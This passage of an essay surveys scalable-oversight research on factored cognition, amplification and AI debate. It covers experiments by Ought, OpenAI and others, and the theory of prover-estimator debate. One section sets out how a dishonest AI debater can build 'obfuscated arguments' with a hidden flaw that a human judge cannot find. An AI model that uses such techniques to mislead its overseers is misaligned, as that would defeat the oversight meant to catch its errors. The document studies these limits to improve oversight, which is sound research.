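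Saunders therefore thinks it is misleading to describe the low-bandwidth version as an AI learning to reason from humans. People would have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would learn the result. Even a sensible-looking way to split a question can be a mistake. He gives the example of dividing "What action does the user want me to take?" into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" If the first answer is slightly wrong, the second group will faithfully find the best action for the wrong values, which is an interaction fault in the pipeline itself.

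Christiano also recognizes that the restriction conflicts with universality, because a tree that never shows people large inputs will lack any know-how they can only use on large inputs. He suggests judging such a tree from an equally restricted point of view, and then asking whether that point of view is good enough for safety. He thinks this is probably all right, but admits that it risks begging the question. High-bandwidth overseers keep their ordinary understanding but are easier to corrupt, so protecting them by restricting their inputs may remove the understanding that made human overseers useful.

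### Is one person's understanding built the same way?

Harth argues that all extended thinking works by finding and solving subproblems, including the thinking by which a person comes to understand something new. Most people can't see the answer to 12 × 17 at once, so they think of easier problems, first 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, and finally 170 + 34. Someone choosing a present for a friend does something similar when she asks herself what the friend has complained about lately. If Harth is right, it is no objection to a tree that each member does only small steps, because one person thinks that way too.

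Harth nevertheless doubts that the tree would become superintelligent. A person who thinks alone for a hundred years can let each answer shape her next question, millions of times over. A member of the tree with an hour gets excellent answers but can ask only a few dozen questions. In Harth's simple model, each answer increases progress by a fixed fraction c, so t questions multiply it by (1 + c)ᵗ. If c is 10%, thirty questions multiply progress by about 17. A lone thinker who gains only a thousandth as much from each question needs about 28,600 questions to reach the same point, but she has time for them and can keep going. The exact growth rule is a guess, but its underlying assumption, that people learn which questions to ask partly by answering earlier ones, seems right.

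Harth also worries that everything has to pass between members as text. A group might spend a thousand hours on a subquestion and discover something more important than the answer, but the person who asked would receive only the answer.

One response is that a member could also ask the tree what to ask next. CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, says in its account of factored cognition that if tasks can be factored, so can the task of factoring them. Harth replies that a good answer depends on what the member has learned so far. Early on, "How should I approach this?" may be enough. An hour later, she would have to ask how to approach it *given everything she now knows*, and explaining all that may take as long as finding the next question herself.

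Another response is that a large enough tree can try an enormous number of ways to split a problem. If each member consults two others and the tree is 100 levels deep, it has about 10³⁰ members. Harth sets this kind of brute force aside. Christiano grants that searching through possible solutions just replaces the problem of finding a good one with that of judging securely whether it is good. This helps with a mathematical proof, which people can check line by line. But judging an economic policy may be nearly as hard as finding a good one, and a search through 10³⁰ options will turn up a great many that merely look good.

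### Who finds the right way to split it?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher who has worked at several growing companies, thinks the hard part is finding a way to divide the problem. He accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, but he thinks people are bad at finding good new ways to divide problems, and that this is a major reason large organizations work poorly even when their staff mean well. A factory can be useful even if only some problems can be divided, but a plan that relies on amplification for everything can fail because of a single subproblem that nobody manages to divide.

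Wentworth's example is a contract. A business owner knows what she wants but not the law, so she works with a lawyer who doesn't know her business. He expects them to write a worse contract together than an owner who was also a lawyer would write alone. The owner may never mention that she plans to sell the company in two years, because she doesn't know it matters, and the lawyer may not think to ask. Businesses have had good reason for centuries to solve this problem, but Wentworth doesn't think they have found a general solution.

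A defender of amplification can point to several differences between companies and trees. Copies of the same person don't compete for promotion. If one model plays every role, developers only have to teach it once how to work with its copies. An idealized tree also doesn't have to be efficient. The person at the top could pass on her question without splitting it, and let thousands of teams try different approaches and criticize one another, as scientists do. So companies are a poor guide to the limits of a tree with unlimited resources, though a better guide to those of a tree with a limited budget.

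Wentworth replies that some judgments can't be delegated. If you can't tell a real expert from an impressive fraud, you probably can't tell who would be good at spotting frauds either, so hiring more advisers won't help. He argues similarly that if nobody knows which questions are missing from the tree, running it won't reveal them. He acknowledges that the same is true of a person thinking alone, and that nobody can do better than their own best reasoning. But he thinks anyone who replaces that reasoning has to show that the replacement won't miss more.

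Harth is closer here to Wentworth than to an optimist about trees. He suspects that finding the decomposition may be most of the work of thinking. He is more hopeful about debate, where skilled AI debaters supply the decomposition.

### Can a tree divide the job of seeing the whole?

These arguments don't settle whether someone in the tree has to understand how the pieces fit together, or whether the tree can divide that job like any other.

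Understanding of the parts sometimes does carry over to the whole. A hospital could assign a reviewer to each of the three pairs of parts in the infusion pump. The reviewer who got the clock and the dose calculation would have a good chance of finding the double dose without understanding the rest of the pump. Software with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, which is too many for a hospital's staff but not for AI reviewers. If a fault arises only when three parts interact, there are about 166 million combinations to check, which an idealized tree could still manage. So no one needs an overview if faults involve only a few parts at a time, somebody has listed the parts, and the reviewers know what to look for in each combination.

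The job is harder to divide when work on one part should change what the other parts are. For example, a team building a laser scanner might find that its laser isn't precise enough. The best solution may be a different algorithm, or the discovery that the customer never needed such precision. A team member who asks the tree for a better laser will get good advice about lasers, but to see the alternatives, somebody has to know a fair amount about the laser, the algorithm and the customer at once. In a meeting, a colleague who knew the customer could interrupt, but a member of a tree can't do so after she has handed in her answer and left. Some versions of HCH let members go back to the same colleague and refer others to her. This makes the tree more like a meeting but also gives each member more to read.

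A person can have the overview without understanding everything. An executive who knows what each department contributes, and how the contributions combine, can apply her own judgment to the plan even if she couldn't do any department's work. By Yudkowsky's standard, her good intentions can then affect the plan, but not a flaw buried in the details. A high-bandwidth tree could have such a person at the top. In a low-bandwidth tree, nobody ever reads more than a few words, so the overview can exist only in the rules that connect the members. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post argues that if members just do their duty faithfully, their own alignment hardly matters. The result then depends on whether someone chose the right way to combine their work, which the commenter thinks is as hard as the original alignment problem.

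## What happened when people worked on pieces without seeing the whole?

Christiano expected that people would soon show they could divide up hard thinking. Researchers have since tried it with programmers, readers and language models. The experiments are mostly small, and in most of the successful ones, someone who understood the whole task had divided it up beforehand.

### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a programming relay. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then handed over the code and a page of notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved by writing short programs. One problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Ought thought a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem.

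The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four of them in 48 hours of combined work. That comes to 288 turns, or about seven per problem, which means many chains were too short to be a fair test. Only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Ought didn't properly compare the relay with people working alone, and concluded only that the relay was probably less efficient, at least with inexperienced players.

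The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on a problem about "pandigital step numbers", which contain all ten digits and in which neighboring digits always differ by one, such as 9,876,543,210. The program recorded which digits appeared in a number, but one line failed to record the first digit. With this bug, the program would count 9,876,543,210 as having no 9. The bug was still there when the last player finished, and it probably contributed to the chain's failure.

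The mistake is easy to understand once someone points it out, but to find it, a player had to know both what the record was for and how the program filled it in. Each player had ten minutes to read the problem, the notes and the code. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. They made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

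The wheel builders in Lille learned their wheel's speed after every try, but the players could learn from Project Euler only whether their final answer was right. One chain's answer counted as wrong because it was off by about 0.00000001.

### One step of an argument

Ought's next experiment, published in 2020, was closer to an oversight pipeline. It used what Ought calls factored evaluation, in which each judge sees one step of an argument and a rule combines their judgments into a verdict on the conclusion.

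An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then wrote an argument for the claim. A second expert, who had also read the review, chose quotations that undermined the argument. The judges, who hadn't read the review, saw only the claim at depth 0. At depth 1 they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2 the claim rested on several subclaims. Some judges decided whether the quotations supported one subclaim, while others decided whether the claim would be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if every step did.

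Ought analyzed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgments. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of verdicts that were right.

| | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
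| Depth 2 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Depth 0 had perfect precision because it accepted only two claims, both true. Depth 1 accepted nine true claims and two false ones, and depth 2 accepted ten true claims and one false one, so they barely differ. Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time.

Ought also chose the rule for passing a step after seeing the data. For each depth, it picked the rule that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. At depth 2, the chosen rule relied almost entirely on the most skeptical judge, and passed a step if that person thought it more than 23% likely to be valid. Other rules did much worse. Passing a step when the median judge thought it more than 75% likely to be valid gave a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.25 and an accuracy of 0.55. Using the 25th percentile of the judgments and a threshold of 50% gave a precision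 of 0.60, a recall of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.59.

The judgments therefore contained some information about which arguments were bad, but the best figures probably overstate how well the method would do on new arguments. Ought's staff wrote the claims and the arguments, and chose claims that suited a tree of depth 2. Some judges at depth 2 also had more text to read than those at depth 1.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that most proposals for scalable oversight assume a single person can give a clear and correct judgment on each subtask. That assumption failed even for short arguments about film reviews, where judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely about it.

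### Evidence spread over the whole review

One false claim that passed was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The reviewer was describing immature people in their twenties, but the supporting quotations were lines where the reviewer called the activists rich "kids" angry at their parents and said the film was about "slumming brats". A judge who reads only those lines has good reason to think the claim is likely.

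Anyone who read the whole review could work this out. One of the activists is a college graduate, and other remarks also suggest that the group is past high-school age. But these remarks were in different places, and the second expert could quote only 200 characters of a review that might run to 5,000. No short passage was enough to correct the impression. In Ought's notation, where S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text, P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1, so the judge could reason well from q and still reach the wrong verdict.

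The second expert could object only by quoting the review, and sometimes the review contained nothing to quote against a false claim. In another example, the false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but not whether the politics was the reason for the excitement. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic take on history. In eight of the nine false positives Ought examined, judges overlooked missing evidence.

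True claims could fail for a similar reason. A paragraph in one review describes how a decent woman named Ruth suffers one petty cruelty after another until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no single sentence does, so an argument built from short quotations can't easily convey that.

Ought suggests letting the second expert write objections in their own words, and building larger trees so that each step is simpler. Letting the expert write objections freely would probably have worked for the activists, since "one of them has finished college" is a short sentence. But the expert could write it because they had read the whole review, and no one could do the same for AI-written work that can't be read in full.

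### One function at a time

People can do well with small pieces if someone has designed the pieces carefully. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza had 28 developers build part of an online shop in four-hour sessions. Fourteen worked alone in the usual way, with access to the whole program of about 2,000 lines. The other fourteen worked in two crowds of seven. Each crowd member received the description of a single function, picked one thing it should do, and wrote a test and the code for it without seeing the rest of the program. Crowd members also reviewed one another's work, and rejected 46 of 94 pieces in one session and 43 of 130 in the other.

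The finished program was supposed to have 39 behaviors, such as handling a particular kind of request correctly. A developer working alone completed 5.3 of them on average, while a crowd completed 29.5. Per hour of each person's time, developers completed 1.6 behaviors alone and 1.2 in a crowd, so working on pieces made them about a quarter less productive but let seven people work at once. Four experienced programmers, who didn't know which code came from which group, rated the crowds' code 3.7 out of 5 and the individuals' code 3.3, a difference that could be due to chance.

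Crowd members also got started faster, finishing their first task in 44 minutes instead of 164. Their first task was much smaller, though, at about seven lines of code instead of 51.

The crowds did far better than the relay, and a likely reason is that the experimenters had already designed the program by deciding which functions it needed and writing a description of each. Aghayi and LaToza didn't measure how long this took. In an industrial project they had studied separately, a designer and an engineer spent two weeks analyzing requirements and preparing materials for six workers, who then built the program in four weeks. The crowds didn't need to understand the whole program because other people had understood it and put what the crowds needed into the descriptions.

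The experiment was also an easy test in other ways. The developers wrote new code, whereas changing an existing program often requires knowing what else depends on the code being changed. The final tests checked one behavior at a time, so they could have missed faults that arise when several functions run together. The experiment also had no comparison group of seven developers who could all see the whole program, so it isn't clear how much the restricted view helped or hurt.

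### Early experiments with models

Amplification replaces most of the people with copies of a model. Christiano and colleagues tried it in 2018 on five artificial tasks, using a fixed program instead of a human to split up the questions. In one task, the model is given a table showing where each of 64 positions leads, and has to work out where someone would end up after, for example, 40 jumps. The program splits this into two questions: where would they be after 20 jumps, and where would they be after 20 more?

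The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers to the full questions. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the task, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. This showed that the training process could work without anyone supplying the final answers. But 20 jumps followed by another 20 always make 40, so if both parts are right, the whole must be right. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments gave no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

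Three years later, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried a messier task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), they trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize novels and other books. A simple program cut each book into chunks. The model summarized the chunks, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. To train the model, people wrote or compared summaries at each level without reading the whole book. Collecting the same feedback from people who had read entire books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

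About 5% of the books got a summary as good as a human's. The other summaries mostly made sense, but they often left out important details or missed the broader context. For example, a less fully trained model's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* spends two sentences on a woman named Laura who has breast cancer. The fully trained model's best summary begins with the 2008 election and leaves out the childhood and early career that the human summary covers.

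Wu and colleagues note that someone can trace an isolated fact back through the tree of summaries to the original text. A reader who wonders why Laura is there could do this, but a reader who doesn't know that Obama's childhood is missing would have nothing to trace. The model also needed more than its own chunk because later passages made little sense in isolation, so the researchers gave it summaries of what had come before.

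### A million steps without an error

Dividing work into many steps also lets small error rates compound. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and one mistake ruins the result, a chain of 20 steps succeeds only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). With 99% accuracy per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, overcame this by voting on every step. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, separate copies of an inexpensive model, GPT-4.1-mini, received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and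 proposed the next move and the position it would lead to. The system accepted a proposal once it was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because the model's reasoning had usually gone wrong when it produced them. The system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

A formula shows why voting is so effective. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. The chance that the right answer is the first to get k votes ahead is

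pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote has a 0.95 chance of being correct (p) and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win (k), the chance of getting a step right is about 0.99985. A chain of 20 steps then succeeds 99.7% of the time, instead of 36% without voting. In the puzzle, the model made a mistake roughly once in a thousand moves, so a lead of three votes gives about a 99.9% chance of completing all million moves correctly. Longer tasks need only slightly bigger leads, because the necessary k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

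Meyerson and colleagues split the problem into steps themselves. They defined a step as one move and put the strategy in every prompt, although it was the one models most often suggest when they aren't given one. They say they were testing the ability to follow a plan, not the insight needed to find one. In a preliminary experiment, models also proposed ways to split up a problem and voted on them, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. For them, the main open question about how widely the method applies is whether there are important problems that can't be split into such easy steps.

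### Mistakes that voting can't fix

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gets a particular step right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, accepting an answer only once it leads by three votes cuts the chance of getting that step right to 23%. Requiring a lead of ten cuts it to under 2%.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. With 12 pieces on each side, the solution takes only 168 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini, working on one isolated move at a time with the strategy in its prompt, never solved it in 50 attempts. Voting raised the success rate to 16%. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was consistently wrong, failing more than half the time.

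Pushkin and Abbé raised the success rate to 56% by having the model plan eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagreed, and by combining plans that started from neighboring positions. A bad move may lead to an obvious contradiction a few moves later, which a model that looks at only one move never reaches. Still, having the model work on isolated moves generally worked better than having it write out the whole solution at once. Different models also struggled with different moves, so a vote among several models might get past some of the hard ones.

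Voting also misses interaction faults, but for a different reason. Suppose each of the three infusion pump reviewers has a 95% chance of judging correctly whether her part meets its specification. All three are right about 86% of the time (0.95³). If several reviewers vote on each part and an answer needs a lead of three votes, the chance that all three answers are right rises to more than 99.9%. But the patient still gets a double dose, because every part does meet its specification and the correct answer to all three questions is "yes". Adding judges to the film experiment wouldn't have helped either, since most people who saw only the quotations about "kids" and "brats" would sensibly have believed them.

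Voting doesn't help anyone think of a question about how the parts work together, such as what happens to the next dose when a nurse resets the clock. Once somebody adds that question, voting becomes useful again. Reviewers may often answer it wrong, and votes can correct them if the mistakes are mostly random.

### Giving people the hard pieces

A model can also do most of a task, with people handling only the parts where its confidence is low. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested this on 191 questions that were difficult for GPT-5-mini. The model split each question into subtasks and answered them. People then answered any subtask on which the model's confidence was below 80%, and the model combined the results.

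This improved on people's unaided accuracy by 25 percentage points for questions about long texts, 18 points for very hard exam questions and 10 points for questions that require looking up facts. Each figure comes from about 30 questions at most, so the exact sizes mean little. Accuracy did not improve on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues think this is because the model broke down the topic of the conversation instead of the question of whether the AI was being deceptive.

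Unlike Ought's judges, these people could see the whole list of subtasks and the model's proposed answers. That doesn't help much if no subtask covers what matters. Two statements can each seem innocent alone but conflict with each other, so a list of questions about individual statements can miss the lie. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* similarly warns that decomposition can fail when subtasks lose their context.

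### Experts who can only say no

Some work doesn't split into subtasks, but specialists may still be able to judge it from their own fields. A cardiologist can be sure that a patient's illness has nothing to do with the heart without knowing what the illness is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such rejections to estimate how often an AI is right, even if no expert can answer the questions.

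Each question has several possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The method picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer is hers. If she says no, the researchers check whether the AI had chosen the answer she ruled out. Suppose there are four options and the AI is right 85% of the time. When it is wrong, there is a one-in-three chance that the specialist has ruled out the very answer it chose, so these rejections expose 5% of its answers as wrong. Multiplying by three gives the true error rate of 15%. More generally, if there are K options and the AI avoids the rejected one in a share q of cases, its estimated accuracy is

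(K − 1)q − (K − 2)

A rejection gives less information than a full answer, so in this example the method needs about 3.4 times as many rejections as full answers to get an equally precise estimate. On a set of medical exam questions, 300 rejections per run gave an average estimate of 92.7%, which matched the accuracy calculated from the full answer key. The method did worse on a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, where it estimated 11% and a sample of correct answers gave 19%, both with wide margins of error. Yin and colleagues generated the rejections in all these tests from known answers, without specialists, so they haven't shown how reliable real experts would be.

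If the experts are reliable, this is good evidence about an AI's overall accuracy, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the cases. It is much less useful for a decision about one patient. A rejection can show that a diagnosis is wrong, but an AI diagnosis that isn't rejected may still be wrong in a way that a different specialist would have noticed.

The method also assumes that one of the options is correct. Yin and colleagues suggest that it could help with debugging, where engineers could each confirm that a fault doesn't come from their component. The engineers responsible for the infusion pump's clock, dose calculation and alarm could all say this truthfully. A hospital that asked only one of them would go on suspecting the other two parts, but denials from all three about the same overdose would strongly suggest that the fault lies in how the parts work together.

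## Does a debate leave the judge with understanding or only a verdict?

In Ought's film experiment, people judged every step of an argument and a rule combined their verdicts. A debate between two AI systems needs far fewer judgments, because the debaters choose which step the judge will settle. This saves a great deal of human time, but the judge never sees most of the reasons for the answer.

### One path through the tree

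Suppose an AI system called Alice claims that a program is safe. She supports this with three subclaims, and could support each of those with three more, and so on for ten levels. The bottom level would contain 59,049 claims (3¹⁰), each simple enough for a person to check. In the debate, her opponent Bob picks whichever of the first three subclaims he thinks is false. Alice supports it with three more subclaims, Bob picks one of those, and they go on until the judge checks a single claim at the bottom. By then the judge has read 30 of the 88,572 subclaims in the tree.

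If that last claim is true, Alice wins. The judge has some reason to believe her about the whole program, because Bob could have taken any other path and would have taken one that led to a false claim if he had known of one. But the judge is trusting that Alice could also have defended the claims at the other 59,048 endpoints, and doesn't know what those claims are.

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate how much debate can help a judge. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose Alice says there are 169. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and she says 95 up to 500 and 74 above it. These add up to 169, so at least one is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to the second. Alice splits that range in half again, and after about ten rounds they reach a single number she has wrongly counted as prime, such as 951. The judge sees that 951 is 3 × 317 and rules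 against her. For numbers up to a trillion, the debate would take only about 40 rounds.

Their theorem generalizes the example. The judge can do only quick calculations, whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If both debaters play perfectly, she can still decide any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with similarly limited memory but unlimited time. One such question is who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves. The proof works because any question in PSPACE can be rewritten as a game of moderate length whose final position is easy to score. The first player can force a win exactly when the answer is yes, so the debaters play the game and the judge scores the final position.

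In a real game of Go, a novice can likewise tell who won by counting the points at the end, without understanding any of the moves.

Irving and colleagues worry about whether people could judge debates on subjects they know nothing about. They imagine a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The debaters agree that the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. But one debater, Alice, denies that the free functor is unique. Someone who has never heard of a functor can see that its uniqueness follows from the three agreed statements, and rule against Alice. Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy, and they leave open whether people can judge this way reliably. If they can, the judge gets a sound verdict on a proof she doesn't understand.

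A judge can also learn much more from a debate that exposes a fault than from one that ends in approval. Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate whether the infusion pump is ready for release. Bob says that if a technician sets the clock back at 02:10, the pump will repeat the 02:00 dose. Alice denies it, and they narrow the dispute to a few lines of code, where the judge sees that the pump keeps no record of the doses it has given. She can now explain the double dose and predict what would happen if the technician set the clock back by an hour instead. If Bob had found nothing and Alice had won, the judge would know only that a capable opponent had failed to find a fault, and she couldn't say what a power cut would do.

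### A flaw that nobody can find

In the prime number debate, Bob always knows which half of the range contains the mistake because the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real AI system has. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often exploit an opponent's limits with what they call an obfuscated argument.

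Suppose Alice gives an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong. Bob has worked out by another method that her conclusion is false, but neither of them knows which step is wrong. If Bob picks a step at random, he finds the flaw one time in a hundred. In the other 99 debates, the judge sees a correct step and Alice wins. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, someone would have to check 95 steps, which defeats the purpose of the debate.

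The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about an honest argument. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who trusts it and one who doesn't, and a step that almost certainly turns out to be correct.

Alice can build a flawed argument without knowing where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano describe a way to do this in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, she picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false and the second is true, because logicians treat an if-then statement as true whenever its condition is false. Exactly one of her two assertions is wrong, and she may not know which. She can split each of them in a similar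 way, and after seven rounds she has 128 assertions, one of which is false.

They thought they could build arguments like this for all the physics problems they had been studying. The honest arguments weren't tidy enough to stand out by comparison. They began writing out two of them, and each already had about 30 claims with less than half of its tree filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim at the bottom of the tree for the honest side to win.

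Experts often reach a conclusion in a different way from how they would have to argue for it in a debate. A physicist may recognize the right approach because she has solved hundreds of similar problems, and she may be justifiably 90% confident without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check at every step. She may also notice that the other debater is approaching the problem in an oddly messy way. Barnes and Christiano point out that she may be unable to convey this kind of intuition to the judge. One debater then understands the problem, but the judge gets neither that understanding nor a reliable verdict.

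Writing out the whole argument for people to check is often impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version humans can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust only arguments in which random checking would work. Some arguments are small enough for this. Others are robust, meaning that the conclusion would fail only if many steps were wrong. Random checks would then probably find a wrong step, as with the conference timetable that broke one requirement in ten.

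### Betting on the debater's estimates

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, have him state how likely each claim is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the main question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
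2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. These imply a new probability for the claim that Alice split.
4. Alice gains points if the new probability differs from the old one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction. Bob's score is the reverse of hers.
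5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
6. At the bottom of the tree, a human judgment replaces Bob's new estimate.

Suppose Bob first says that a claim is 90% likely, but his estimates for the subclaims imply only 60%. If Alice said that 90% was too high, she earns 0.3 points, multiplied by a weight that increases each round. If she said it was too low, she loses the same amount.

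In the argument with 100 steps and one hidden flaw, Bob says that each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and that exactly one is. This lets him reject the conclusion without committing to where the flaw is. Alice can choose any step to examine, but it will almost certainly be correct, and Bob has already said that it is 99% likely to be. His estimate is off by one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing.

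The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of levels and let ρ (rho) measure how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. The first part covers an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim correctly. On nearly all questions, whatever Bob does, she can secure an average payoff of at least

1 / ρᵈ⁺¹

The second part covers any Alice at all. There is always a Bob, needing only moderately more computing power than she has, who can hold her average payoff across questions to at most

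(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

Here η is a small error that Bob can reduce by computing more. So Alice can't do well on average by being wrong. Under the somewhat stricter conditions of a second theorem, an Alice who has found her best strategy answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions correctly, which is more than 95% if ε is 1%.

The first part holds only if the argument is stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies found effective. A quarter of those favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance. The 100-step argument has a ρ of 100 because its conclusion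 needs every step. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could have a 100% chance of being wrong.

Stability also determines how many debates it takes to train the debaters. In the tree with three subclaims per claim and ten levels, training takes on the order of ρ¹⁰ debates. If every claim needs all three of its subclaims, ρ is 3 and the number is 59,049, which is no better than trying every endpoint. If all the subclaims are true and each claim needs only two of them, ρ is 1.5 and the number is about 58.

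Some correct arguments are unstable, and an honest Alice who has no other argument will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method can't distinguish a true unstable argument from a false one. The computation Bob needs also grows quickly with the number of subclaims he has to consider at once. It includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is 512 for three but about 10⁹⁰ for a hundred, so Alice would have to spread a 100-step argument over several levels.

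The original 2025 definition of stability made the main theorem wrong, and three of the current coauthors found and fixed the error. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its method for constructing him requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training produces him.

If it does, the payoffs push Alice toward correct answers even when nobody can find the mistakes in her bad ones. This is a significant improvement over ordinary debate, but the judge doesn't understand any more than before. The human still checks one claim at the bottom, and Bob can beat a false argument without learning what is wrong with it.

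### What human judges take away

In the first debate experiment, the judge was a neural network that Irving and colleagues trained to recognize handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. Six pixels are far too few to show a digit, so the improvement came from which pixels the debaters chose.

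*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed early results with people. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer difficult reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. But those debates supplied missing facts, which the judge may be able to use without following any difficult reasoning.

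Carro and colleagues ran their own experiments with statements about ten areas of science and technology, such as quantum computers and images of black holes. People in one group chose which of two statements they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. A second group talked with a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, which could be the false one. A third group read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one.

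| | People | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before (0–100) | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Single adviser, same question | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |
| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.028). It is unlikely that part of it came from confused readers switching at random, though this was possible because people started below 50%. Of the 54 people who were wrong, 19 switched to the right answer, while only four of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. The single adviser made people much more confident but no more accurate.

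Still, 57.6% is low when guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who started with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They were still wrong more often than right, even though one side of the debate they read was telling the truth.

Combining judges helped somewhat. Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy went from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

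### Did the judges learn anything they could use elsewhere?

Of the results in these experiments, the third row of the table comes closest to testing understanding. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. The related question could be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Remembering only which side won the debate would not help someone answer it.

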